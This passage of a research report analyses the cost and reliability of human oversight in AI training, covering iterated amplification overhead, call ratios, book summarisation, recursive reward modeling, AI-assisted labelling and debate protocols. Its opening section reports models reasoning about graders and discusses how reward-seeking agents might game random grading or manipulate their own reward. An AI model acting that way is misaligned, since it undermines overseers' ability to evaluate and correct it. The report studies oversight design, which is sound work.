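Models do look for such clues. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about graders in about 30% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

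The best protection is to choose the graded episodes at random after they have ended, so that nothing in an episode can reveal whether it will be graded. An agent that cares only about reward then does best to act in every episode as if it will be graded, whether the chance is 1% or 100%, because only graded episodes affect its reward. Developers would have to keep grading a random share of episodes after training, since an agent that knows grading has stopped no longer has this incentive.

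Random grading works less well on an agent that pursues high reward only as a means to something else, such as avoiding being retrained. Such an agent may accept a 1% chance of being caught. Penalising the episodes in which it is caught may not change its aims, and Højmark and colleagues expect that such training could instead teach a reward-seeking model more about what graders check.

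## What overseer calls cost in iterated amplification

Thorough investigations can correct a biased judge only if training needs few of them. In iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's plan for repeating amplification and distillation many times, every evaluation takes a lot of work because the overseer is a person who consults many copies of the current agent. In a 2017 essay, Christiano worked out how rarely training would have to use such an overseer to remain competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning.

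### Four sources of overhead

Overhead is the extra cost of training an agent this way, as a percentage of what ordinary training costs. Christiano hoped that this percentage would shrink towards zero as learning algorithms improve. His estimate for one agent is

overhead = s + r × c.

The first term, s, is the slowdown from learning the reward and making the agent robust. An agent may need more practice with a learned reward function than with a given one, and adversarial training requires more runs. Christiano thought it plausible but far from certain that s would become small. One hopeful sign was that adversarial training can also improve an agent's performance on its task, in which case some of the extra time is useful anyway.

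The call ratio, r, is the number of overseer calls during training divided by the number of agent runs. The relative cost, c, is the cost of one overseer call divided by the cost of one agent run. If a person thinks for an hour and consults the agent thousands of times, c is in the thousands. Christiano left open whether c would be a hundred, a thousand or a million.

He said he would be happy with a 10% slowdown and one call per 10,000 runs to an overseer a thousand times as expensive as the agent. The overhead is then 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%. The table shows the overhead for other values, with the slowdown kept at 10%.

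| Call ratio | Overseer costs 100 runs | Overseer costs 1,000 runs | Overseer costs 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 11% | 20% | 10,010% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 110% | 100,010% |
| 1% | 110% | 1,010% | 1,000,010% |

If one call to the overseer takes as much computation as a thousand runs of the agent, consulting it on 1% of runs makes training take about eleven times as much computation as usual. If a call takes as much as a million runs, training has to consult the overseer far less often, and one call in ten million runs would stay within Christiano's 20%.

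His fourth factor is the number of agents. Amplification trains a series of agents, each helping to oversee the next. If every agent takes equally long to train, ten agents take ten times as long as one. But the early agents are less capable and might need less training. If each takes a fifth as long as its successor, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the training time of the last agent, an overhead of 25%. If each takes half as long, the overhead is 100%, and if each takes nine-tenths as long, a long series takes ten times as long as its last agent. Combining the 25% overhead with the 20% overhead for each agent gives 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5, or a total overhead of 50%.

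Each agent could also start from its predecessor's network instead of learning everything again. Christiano thought the most practical version might be a single agent that helps the overseer while it is being trained. Such an agent could manipulate its own reward, and the manipulated reward could then encourage more manipulation. To prevent this, the overseer would sometimes have to judge without the agent's help or consult an older copy of it.

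### Converting "less than 1%" into a call ratio

In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. That figure is not a call ratio, because it measures how much of the behaviour people saw rather than how often someone asked them for a judgement. If the clips had been twice as long, people would have seen twice as much of an Atari agent's play but answered the same number of questions.

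Converting the figure depends on whether a run of the agent means one step, one clip or one game. The table uses Christiano and colleagues' 50 million steps and 5,500 comparisons, with an assumed five minutes per game. It prices labour and computing at their 2017 rates, about 0.7 cents per comparison and $25 per agent.

| What counts as a run | Runs in training | Call ratio | Cost of one comparison, in runs | Call ratio × cost |
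|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 50,000,000 | 0.011% | 14,400 | 158% |
| One clip of 25 steps | 2,000,000 | 0.28% | 576 | 158% |
| One five-minute game | 11,000 | 50% | 3.2 | 158% |

The call ratio can be anything from 0.011% to 50%, but its product with c is always 158%, because that product is the cost of the labels divided by the cost of the computing. A call ratio therefore means little without the matching value of c. Counted in steps, the Atari experiments came very close to Christiano's target of one call in 10,000. But they missed his target for overhead, because a human judgement cost 14,400 times as much as a step, even though the person took only a few seconds and earned the minimum wage.

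The slowdown term wasn't negligible either. For every ten steps the agent took, the reward model typically processed one stored comparison, which contains 50 steps of play. It therefore processed about five steps of judged footage for each new step the agent took, and used each comparison around 900 times. The $25 includes this work, so the agent alone would have cost less than $25, and labelling cost more than 158% of that lower amount.

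For a chatbot, it is natural to count one complete answer as a run. The most label-efficient chatbot training described so far, by Asghari and colleagues, produced 32 answers for each comparison, a call ratio of about 3%, which is 300 times Christiano's target. If each overseer call used as many resources as a thousand answers, and the slowdown was 10%, the overhead would be over 3,000%. The experiment was designed to reduce the number of labels rather than the call ratio, and writing more answers per label would have lowered the ratio without saving any labels.

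A more efficient learner can also make the call ratio look worse. If an agent learns a task in 100,000 runs instead of a million but still needs 1,000 overseer calls, the ratio rises from 0.1% to 1%, even though the overseer does the same amount of work as before and the agent does a tenth as much.

### When to call the overseer

In ALBA, an earlier scheme by Christiano that implements the same strategy, the overseer labels an initial batch, then labels each new run with a fixed small probability.

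Early in training, most of the overseer's labels come from the initial batch. Suppose that batch contains 1,000 labels and the overseer is called on each later run with probability 0.01%. After a million runs the overseer has given about 1,100 labels, a call ratio of 0.11%. The ratio falls to 0.02% after ten million runs and 0.011% after a hundred million. If each overseer call takes the resources of a thousand runs and the slowdown is 10%, the overhead falls from 120% to 30% and then to 21%. So under this rule, short training can't reach the 20% target unless the initial batch is small, however low the later probability is.

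The Atari experiments used a falling rate instead. After the first 500 comparisons, people made roughly one comparison per 2,400 steps at the start of training and one per 26,000 at the end. Continuing the same schedule for another 50 million steps would have added only about 1,350 comparisons, while a fixed probability of 0.01% would have added 5,000. A falling rate fits Christiano's hope that overhead would shrink towards zero, but a fixed rate, which keeps overhead constant, gives the overseer a better chance of noticing when an agent changes its behaviour late in training.

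However, lowering the call ratio can increase the slowdown. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can correct a reward model's predictions with a few randomly chosen labels, but the correction gets noisier as labels get rarer. At a call ratio of 0.01%, the correction multiplies the mean squared error of the predictions by about 10,000. With the predictor from the earlier example, whose mean squared error is 4% of the variance of the returns, the agent would need about 400 times as much practice to measure a policy's average return as precisely as with full labelling. That would be a slowdown of about 40,000%, while Christiano's target is at most 10%.

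To stay within 10%, the mean squared error would have to be about 0.001% of the variance, so a typical prediction would be off by 0.3% of a standard deviation. A reward model trained on human judgements is unlikely to be that accurate. With the less accurate predictor, and an overseer call that uses as many resources as a thousand runs, training uses the fewest resources at a call ratio of about 0.65%. It then needs around 53 times the resources it would need if the agent could see every reward without calling the overseer.

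Agents can avoid this overhead by using uncorrected predictions, as the 2017 agents did, but then they also learn the reward model's mistakes. Christiano's 20% figure therefore seems to depend on a reward model that is either extremely accurate or safe to trust between overseer calls.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's plan that he endorsed as a reasonable account, explains that the rare calls are also meant to deter subversion. A thorough evaluation is extremely resource-intensive, so the amplified overseer carries it out only occasionally, on runs chosen at random, and punishes any subversion very severely. The guide compares this to tax audits, where someone who is 99% sure of getting away with evasion may still pay if the penalty is severe enough.

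Rarer audits require harsher penalties. If an agent gains 1 by cheating whenever nobody checks, auditing 1% of runs deters it only if the penalty is more than 99. If only 0.01% of runs are audited, the penalty has to be nearly 10,000. Penalties that large can destabilise training. At that audit rate, an agent that cheats once in a thousand runs would also be caught on average once in ten million runs. According to the guide, audits must be both thorough and frequent enough, so a developer can't keep cutting the call ratio to save money.

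### Wei Dai's doubts

In a comment on another of Christiano's essays, about designing reward functions, Wei Dai asked why an expensive overseer wouldn't put Christiano's agents at a disadvantage, since other developers would train theirs with reward functions that are quick to compute.

Christiano replied that the expense is acceptable only if training calls the overseer rarely enough. If the overseer costs ten times as much as the policy, training has to call it less than a tenth as often as it runs the policy. At a tenth, oversight costs as much as running the agent, doubling the total. Keeping oversight to 10%, as in the 2017 estimate, would mean having the same overseer judge only one run in a hundred. Christiano added that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether, depending on how well it works.

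Dai wasn't satisfied, and asked whether there was any reason to expect semi-supervised reinforcement learning to compete with the standard kind. He also questioned the need for reinforcement learning at all. He thought people use it when nobody can demonstrate the task, when evaluating takes less work than demonstrating, or when they want the agent to do better than its teachers. None of these reasons seemed to apply, since an amplified overseer can demonstrate the task at the level the agent is supposed to reach, and the agent could learn by imitation.

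His other doubt was about the agent's own computation. An agent with a simple reward function might learn an accurate internal copy of it and use that copy to test many possible actions. An agent trained by a resource-intensive overseer would have to predict a much more complicated judge. Each test would take more computation, so the agent could consider fewer actions, and it would have less capacity left for finding good ones. In that case the agent would be at a disadvantage even if the overseer's labels took no resources to produce.

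Christiano partly answered this in the discussion. He didn't see how imitation could be competitive unless reinforcement learning added nothing, in which case there would be nothing to worry about. He also thought the overseer had to know everything the agent knows. Suppose an action works well for reasons the overseer can't discover. If the overseer rejects it, the agent loses a useful ability. If the overseer approves it because similar actions have looked good before, the agent may learn to produce things that only look good. He admitted that it was far from obvious how an overseer could keep up with everything an agent learns in training. This suggests that c won't stay fixed, because a more knowledgeable agent needs a more thorough overseer.

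The 2017 experiments provide some evidence on Dai's first question. Agents trained on few labels nearly matched ordinary training on the robot tasks but fell short in some Atari games, so such training can compete, though not reliably. The experiments provide less evidence on Dai's worry about complicated judges, because the reward functions were simple. For the robots, a network with two layers of 64 units was enough to predict the reward, but a network that small is unlikely to capture a person's view of a research plan.

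Another reader of the same essay worried that a few evaluations don't contain enough information to identify the true reward. At a call ratio of 0.01%, yes-or-no judgements supply at most one bit per 10,000 runs. The objection is weaker for language models than for a robot trained from scratch, because an amplified overseer can give much more information than a yes or no, and pretraining on text already gives the model a lot of information about what people want.

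### Human time and computing have different prices

Christiano's formula measures everything in runs of the agent, but an hour of a person's attention doesn't get cheaper when computers do. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

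The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the article, and is an average over five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later they fall 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work.

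Expert judgements cost much more. Mercor's lowest advertised rate is $45 an hour, and a client would pay around $68 after the company adds its share. An hour-long comparison of professional work would therefore cost about ten thousand times as much as one of the 2017 comparisons, which cost 0.7 cents each. Most of the difference comes from the time a judgement takes, and the rest from the higher hourly rate.

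Suppose an overseer call takes an hour of an expert's time at $70 and 1,000 runs of the agent at 7 cents each. The next table assumes a call ratio of 0.01% and a slowdown of 10%, and shows what happens if the price of a run falls 13-fold a year while the expert's rate stays the same.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the agent | 7 cents | 0.54 cents | 0.041 cents |
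| One overseer call | $140 | $75 | $70 |
| Overseer call, in runs | 2,000 | 14,000 | 170,000 |
| Overhead | 30% | 150% | 1,710% |
| Total cost of 10 million runs | $910,000 | $135,000 | $75,000 |

Cheaper computing cuts the developer's training bill to a twelfth of what it was, but the overhead of human oversight gets much worse, because a rival who does without it would pay only about $4,000. This increases the temptation to leave people out, as Christiano feared when he first wrote about efficient feedback.

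The percentages probably won't rise that quickly, because the 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance, and developers tend to spend what they save on larger models and longer runs. If the price of running the newest model stays at 7 cents, the overhead stays at 30%.

Overseer calls could also stop requiring human time. Another researcher in the discussion with Dai expected people to drop out of the process fairly early, once a model had learned to break questions into parts as a person would. Each call would then consist of about 1,000 runs, and the overhead would stay near 20% whatever the price of computing. However, a mistake in how the model breaks up questions would then affect every judgement, and no person would be there to notice it.

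Judgements may also take longer as agents do longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, report that public models are quickly getting better at abilities that matter for AI research. Suppose an agent completes a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours. Nobody can judge that much work in the three to five seconds people took to compare two Atari clips. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing, one judgement takes 2.7 hours and costs about $180. At that rate, 5,500 judgements would cost about $1 million and take more than seven years of full-time work.

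If a program can check the answer to such a task, training on it needs few human judgements. People need to judge work of similar length that has no checkable answer, like a research plan or a design for a large piece of software. The largest developers can afford a million dollars, as they already spend hundreds of millions a year on human data. It may be harder to find enough qualified people and to get their answers in time. A hundred experts working eight hours a day would need nearly four weeks to give 5,500 such judgements, and the agent would keep changing while they worked.

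## How much human input recursive training has needed in experiments

In setting his target of a 20% overhead, Christiano assumed that training could call the overseer once in 10,000 runs. In the 2018 paper that proposed amplification, he and his colleagues trained agents on five kinds of puzzle. For each kind, training used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to a computer program that stood in for a human expert.

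### A model that imitates the expert

An agent may need millions of practice questions, and no person could split them all into sub-questions and combine the replies from copies of the agent. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the human predictor or H′, to imitate the expert. H′ learns only which sub-question to ask next and how to turn the replies into an answer. The agent answers the sub-questions, so H′ can learn from far fewer examples than the agent.

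Four processes run in parallel:

1. The expert answers some questions with the agent's help, and the program records every sub-question, reply and final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to do what the expert did.
3. H′ takes the expert's place and answers a much larger number of questions, again with the agent's help.
4. The agent learns to give the same answers directly, in one step.

H′ stands in for the expert much as a reward model stands in for a human judge, and in both cases the person has to stay available throughout training. The agent's replies are nonsense at first and become useful later, so H′ has to learn how the expert responds to both kinds.

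One of the puzzles, permutation powering, can be pictured as 64 numbered boxes, each containing a slip of paper with the number of a box on it. No two slips have the same number. At each step, you open a box and go to the one whose number is on the slip. The goal is to find the box you reach after a given number of steps from a given box, for example 13 steps from box 5.

The agent receives the contents of all 64 boxes at once, while the expert can only look into one box at a time. To find where 13 steps from box 5 lead, the expert splits them into 6 + 6 + 1. It asks the agent where six steps from box 5 lead, and the agent replies "box 40". It then asks about six steps from box 40, and the agent replies "box 22". The expert looks into box 22, finds the number 9 and answers "box 9".

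H′ can learn a simple rule from records like this: halve the number of steps, ask twice, and open one more box if the number was odd. The agent learns that 13 steps from box 5 lead to box 9 and later answers such questions directly.

This works only if the agent has already learned where six steps lead. The expert can answer questions about two or three steps without the agent's help, by opening boxes. Once the agent has learned those answers, the expert can use them to answer questions about four to seven steps, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. Nobody ever gives the agent the correct answer to a long question.

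| Puzzle | What the agent has to find | Expert calls |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined by a chain of other variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | The box reached after up to 63 steps | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all entries that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |

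When Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of agent directly on correct answers, it needed tens of millions of them, at least 400 times the number of expert calls that amplification needed for any of the puzzles. Amplification took only modestly more training steps than direct training.

The recursive training also took about twice as much computation per question. Producing each training answer requires running both H′ and the agent between three and ten times, and the agent then trains on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers takes about as long as learning from them. This doubling doesn't depend on how much the expert costs, and it is far more than the 10% slowdown that Christiano allowed for in his overhead formula.

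This many calls would also be less practical if the expert were a person. At 15 minutes per call, as in the earlier example of the design document, 6,000 to 24,000 calls would take 1,500 to 6,000 hours, or up to three working years, for one kind of puzzle.

Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls. Their program always split a question correctly and by the same rule, while a person might split similar questions differently. They acknowledged that the experiments didn't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people do it. They thought imitating a person might require a good language model. Such models now exist and have already learned a lot about how people reason, which may keep the number of calls down.

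The training questions also have to include every kind of sub-question the expert might ask. This is easy in the box puzzle, because a question about 13 steps leads only to questions about fewer steps. In the same paper's example of comparing two designs for a transit system, the expert might ask about building costs, delays and interest rates, and the agent would need practice on all of them.

Even so, Christiano and colleagues expected that learning to split a task would need much less human input than learning the whole task from examples, because splitting a task with the agent's help is easier than doing the task without that help.

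### A hundred thousand labels for summarising books

Wu and colleagues used real people to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise books, a task that no one can judge quickly. A simple program cut each book into passages, so the model didn't have to learn how people split a task. People only had to teach it to summarise a text.

The books averaged over 100,000 words. The program cut a typical one into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each. It then summarised 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time, which gave about 20 section summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left, usually after three rounds.

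Labellers provided about 100,000 labels in total. Some were demonstrations, in which the labeller wrote a summary, and the rest were comparisons between two of the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues don't report how many labels went to each level, but they describe the order:

- At first, people labelled only the 10 to 13 passages at the beginning of each book.
- When those summaries looked reasonable, people also labelled the first section summary.
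- Finally, people labelled summaries from the whole book. The program chose a level at random and then a summary from that level.

Starting with summaries of individual passages saved human time, because there is little point in judging a summary based on bad summaries. In the last stage, each level of summary received roughly the same number of new labels, so the final summary of a book got about as many as the summaries of its 200 passages combined.

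| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Compare two summaries of a passage | 1.8 minutes |
| Write a summary of a passage | 6.5 minutes |
| Compare two summaries, typical for all levels | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Write a summary, typical for all levels | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Read a whole book and write a summary | over 13 hours |

Comparison times are low partly because people usually compared three summaries of the same text with one another, so one reading gave three labels. But most of the time saved comes from splitting up the book.

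Wu and colleagues calculated that the time people spent on their 100,000 labels would have been enough for at most 2,000 summaries by people who had read the whole book. At 13 hours per summary, that is up to 26,000 hours, or 13 working years. The true figure is between that and 3,000 hours, which is the total if every label had been a quick comparison of passage summaries.

The saving of more than 50 times applies to writing summaries. For comparisons it could be much smaller, because someone who has read a book can judge many pairs of summaries. If a person reads for 12 hours and then makes 50 comparisons at five minutes each, the average is about 19 minutes per comparison, including the reading. That is only four to six times as long as with the book split up. However, a model probably learns less from 50 labels on one book than from labels on 50 different books.

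Comparisons were also a better use of time than demonstrations. On passages, a smaller model did about as well when trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons as when trained on 10,000 demonstrations. At the times in the table, the mixture takes about 690 hours to collect, and the demonstrations alone take 1,080. With twice as many labels, the mixture was clearly better than demonstrations alone and still quicker to collect.

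### What the labels achieved

To test the summaries, Wu and colleagues took 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and each rated the other's summary and the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events and mixed up the characters.

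Labels from the higher levels seem to have contributed very little. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first section summary of each book did about as well on whole books as one trained on labels from every level. The last large model, which was trained on the most labels from whole books, was noticeably worse than the one before it.

This is partly encouraging for feedback efficiency, because the model applied what it had learned from easily collected, low-level labels to work that nobody had labelled. But the model most needed to improve at whole-book summaries, and more labels on them didn't help.

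Wu and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. One possible reason is that people agreed less often when working from incoherent summaries, which made the higher-level labels less reliable. Another is that only about a third of the model's training in the last stage was on summarizing passages, which make up roughly 90% of the summaries it writes for a real book. They also couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck.

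Some mistakes came from splitting up the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A judge who sees only the same passage may well accept this summary, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

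### An agent to help judge the next agent

Many tasks are harder to divide than a book, which a program can cut up. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a more general scheme called recursive reward modeling. People first use a reward model to train an agent on a simple task. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, and so on.

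Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every label would take far too long, so one assistant summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and others report on the characters and the prose. People train each assistant with a separate reward model, which is easier because each assistant handles only one aspect of the book. The assistants have to cover everything that matters, because if none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, training gives the writing agent no incentive to make it coherent.

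Leike and colleagues don't estimate how many labels recursive training would take. They expect people to do a smaller share of each evaluation as the tasks get harder, but people also have to train the AI assistants that help them, so the total work may not fall. They treat it as an open question whether a reward model can become accurate enough on a realistic budget.

There are reasons to expect that training more capable agents will take little human input, and reasons to expect that it will take a lot. An agent that can do a wide range of real work may already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, so people would need relatively few labels to show it what they want. The experiments with pretrained language models support this, at least for simple goals such as a cheerful style. But an agent that doesn't generalise as people do may solve tasks in surprising ways, and more labels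 alone may not prevent that. Adversarial training could also require too much human work to be practical, because people would have to judge all the failures it finds.

The paper estimates the cost of getting more feedback by paying people to annotate existing films. There were about 500,000 hours of film in 2014. If annotating an hour of film takes ten hours of work at $10 an hour, the total is about $50 million.

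### Recent experiments with AI-assisted labels

Even in 2025 and 2026, few experiments appear to have trained a model on labels that people gave with AI help and also counted those labels. Two projects from 2025 come close, but neither gives a clear count of human labels.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to write mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked experts to score a random sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Their description of the method doesn't give the sample size. A second model, the verifier, learned to list the errors in a proof and predict the expert's score.

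The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing errors to justify it. To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's lists of errors, and Shao and colleagues trained a checker on those scores. Using the checker raised the average quality of the lists from 0.85 to 0.96, although these ratings came from the checker itself.

The proof-writing model then trained against the verifier. As its proofs improved, the remaining errors became harder for experts to find, so experts received several of the verifier's lists of suspected errors for each proof and could check those instead of searching for errors themselves. Checking is probably easier, and *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) supports this idea with experiments with people and AI systems, in which judging a critique was easier than writing one.

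In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and the checker replaced the experts completely. The program collected many lists of errors for each proof, and the checker examined them. If several lists gave the same lowest score and the checker confirmed their errors, the proof received that score. If the checker confirmed no errors, the proof received full marks. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgements. On the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university competition, the final model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

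Repeated checking works well against errors that the verifier sometimes misses. If each list has an independent 20% chance of including a particular error, the chance that all 16 lists omit it is only about 3%. But if the verifier never recognises a certain kind of error, every list will omit it and the proof will get full marks. Only an expert could then notice the error, and experts no longer labelled proofs at that stage.

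Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the clearest measurement of how much AI help improves human labels, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons, with a different amount of help for each set, and used each set to improve the same reward model. The table shows the model's average score on standard tests for each set.

| Help for the labellers | Score | Gain |
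|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| None | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Notes, search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided labels could be chance. The gain with full help is too large to be chance, but it probably overstates the benefit per hour because looking things up takes time.

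Liu and colleagues started the full project with 80,000 comparisons and added nearly a million over eight rounds, but these totals combine labels from people and language models. The reward model learned mainly from the language models' labels. The team used the human labels to test the reward model and to give the language models examples to follow. In a smaller test, labels from language models without human examples raised the score by only 0.1 points.

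The labellers' assistants were ready-made chatbots such as GPT-4o. The totals exclude the great many human labels already used to train those chatbots. The project therefore shows that AI help can improve labels, but not how many labels it would take to train such assistants from scratch.

*EnGRICH* (2026) reports training its reward model on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which come with critiques based on what people wrote. But these people are explaining their judgements to the model, while recursive oversight needs the model to help people judge.

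Much of the recent work on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, concerns the quality of judgements rather than the number needed for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models through debate, but with feedback from AI instead of people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether a weaker judge gives better labels after a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studied in theory how little of a debate a judge has to read.

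Researchers have also tested people who had AI help, without training a model on their answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that judges are hard to help once they have seen an answer from an AI system they know is usually right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Labels of this quality would still be a poor basis for training. If each question had two possible answers and the mistakes were random, a judgement that is right 57.6% of the time would carry at most 0.017 bits of information. A learner would need about 60 of them to match the information in one judgement that is certain to be right.

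## How the need for labels grows with the depth of the recursion

The box puzzle of 2018 took about six levels of splitting, and a book summary about four. A research plan or a large piece of software could take many more. A task with ten levels may need more labels than one with four to make each step accurate enough, because a mistake in one answer can spoil every answer built on it.

### Errors that double with each level

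Suppose that an answer at the lowest level takes one step, and that an answer at any higher level takes two answers from the level below and one step to combine them. Each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the final answer. An answer with two levels involves three steps, one with three levels involves seven, and one with d levels involves 2^d − 1. The accuracy is therefore

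(1 − e)^(2^d − 1).

With an error rate of 1% per step, accuracy is 99% with one level of recursion and about 73% with five. To keep accuracy at 99%, the error rate has to fall by roughly half with each extra level.

The number of labels, m, that this takes depends on how fast e falls as m rises. In standard learning theory, the error can fall as 1/m if the labels contain no mistakes and the model can represent the right rule exactly. In less favourable conditions, it falls as 1/√m. The table assumes that 1,000 labels bring the error rate down to 1%.

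| Levels | Steps | Accuracy with 1,000 labels | Labels for 99%, if e falls as 1/m | Labels for 99%, if e falls as 1/√m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 7,000 | 49,000 |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 31,000 | 961,000 |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 127,000 | 16 million |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 1 million | 1 billion |

Each extra level doubles the number of labels required at the faster rate and quadruples it at the slower one. If each label takes an expert an hour, labelling for five levels takes at least 15 working years.

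Real models can learn more slowly than either rate. When Stiennon and colleagues used eight times as many comparisons of summaries, their reward models became only a little over three percentage points more accurate. The faster rate would have cut the error to an eighth, and the slower one to about a third. Part of the remaining error was probably disagreement between labellers, which extra labels can't remove.

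### What can stop errors from growing

In many tasks, a single mistake does little harm. Summarising a typical book took about 220 separate summaries. If each had a 1% chance of a mistake, only 11% of books would be summarised without any mistakes, but a poor summary of one passage usually makes little difference to the final result.

Voting can help where mistakes do matter. Suppose the agent answers each yes-or-no subquestion three times and the overseer uses the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability p and the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability about 3p². An answer at the next level relies on two majorities and one new step, so its error rate is about e + 6p², where e is the error rate of the new step. If e and the initial p are both 1%, the error rate settles at about 1.07%, however many levels there are.

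The same labels would then be enough for any depth, but each answer would need six subanswers instead of two. With three votes, this works only if e is below about 4.7%. Above that, the majority is wrong too often and errors grow again from level to level.

An overseer combining two subanswers may also notice that one is absurd and ask again. If the overseer catches half of the wrong subanswers and replaces them with right ones, the error rate grows linearly with depth instead of doubling at each level, reaching about 5% after five levels and 10% after ten. If the overseer catches three-quarters, the error rate never goes above 2%.

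The levels can also share labels. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained one human predictor for all levels, and its rule for halving a number of steps worked as well for 60 steps as for six. With ten levels, sharing could save up to nine-tenths of the labels, but this doesn't slow the growth shown in the table, because those figures already assume that every level uses the same labels.

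### Mistakes that voting can't remove

A shared predictor also repeats its mistakes at every level, and three copies of one model will often give the same wrong answer. Suppose a tenth of each copy's mistakes are shared by all three, so that all three get the same 0.1% of steps wrong. Voting can't correct these mistakes, so accuracy can be at most 97% at five levels and 36% at ten.

One advantage of shared mistakes is that they may be confined to certain subjects, whereas independent mistakes would eventually spoil nearly all answers as the recursion deepens. If a model is always wrong about interest rates and right about everything else, any answer that doesn't involve interest rates will be correct at every depth, but those that do will be wrong however often the overseer asks.

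Splitting a question can also produce subquestions unlike those that people labelled. If 5% of subquestions are unfamiliar and the model gets 20% of those wrong, the average error rate rises from 1% to nearly 2%. Accuracy at five levels then falls from 73% to 54%.

All these figures assume that nothing steers the agent towards the mistakes. But training can push an agent towards whatever its overseer misjudges, as it does with only one level, and recursion also lets the agent choose the subquestions. A low error rate on random questions then offers little protection, as with a single reward model.

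### Debates in which a person checks one step

In a debate, one model proposes an answer and a second earns reward by exposing its mistakes, so a person only has to judge the point in dispute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies how few human judgements this can take. One of its examples is a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions.

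The simplest version of their protocol has three steps:

1. Model A writes out all its reasoning. Wherever the reasoning depends on human judgement, A writes what it thinks a person would say.
2. Model B either accepts the reasoning or points to one step as wrong.
3. A person checks that step, which decides the debate.

If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements per debate would stay constant however many steps the reasoning had. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the person does very little work and the honest model needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires.

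*Debate is efficient with your time* counts every bit the judge has to read. For an input of a million bits, about 20 bits are enough, and nearly all of them specify where the judge should look. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it leaves open how many more queries would be needed if the judge also had to consult people about their values.

Since people don't always agree, A has to predict probabilities. In another of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, A reviews research on caffeine and learning and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. A predicts that three-quarters of raters would call one study flawed. If B objects, people rate the study, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

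Errors too small for such a check to detect can still add up. Suppose a conclusion requires 10,000 favourable judgements, and each is certain to be favourable. If the chance of a favourable answer falls by 0.01 percentage points for each judgement, the chance of reaching the conclusion falls from 100% to 37%.

The theorem for noisy judgement therefore depends on a number K, chosen so that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows as K². For reasoning with T steps, the protocol saves human work only if K is well below √T, which is 100 for 10,000 steps. K is largest, at about T, when any single error spoils the answer, and the theorem then does not guarantee any saving.

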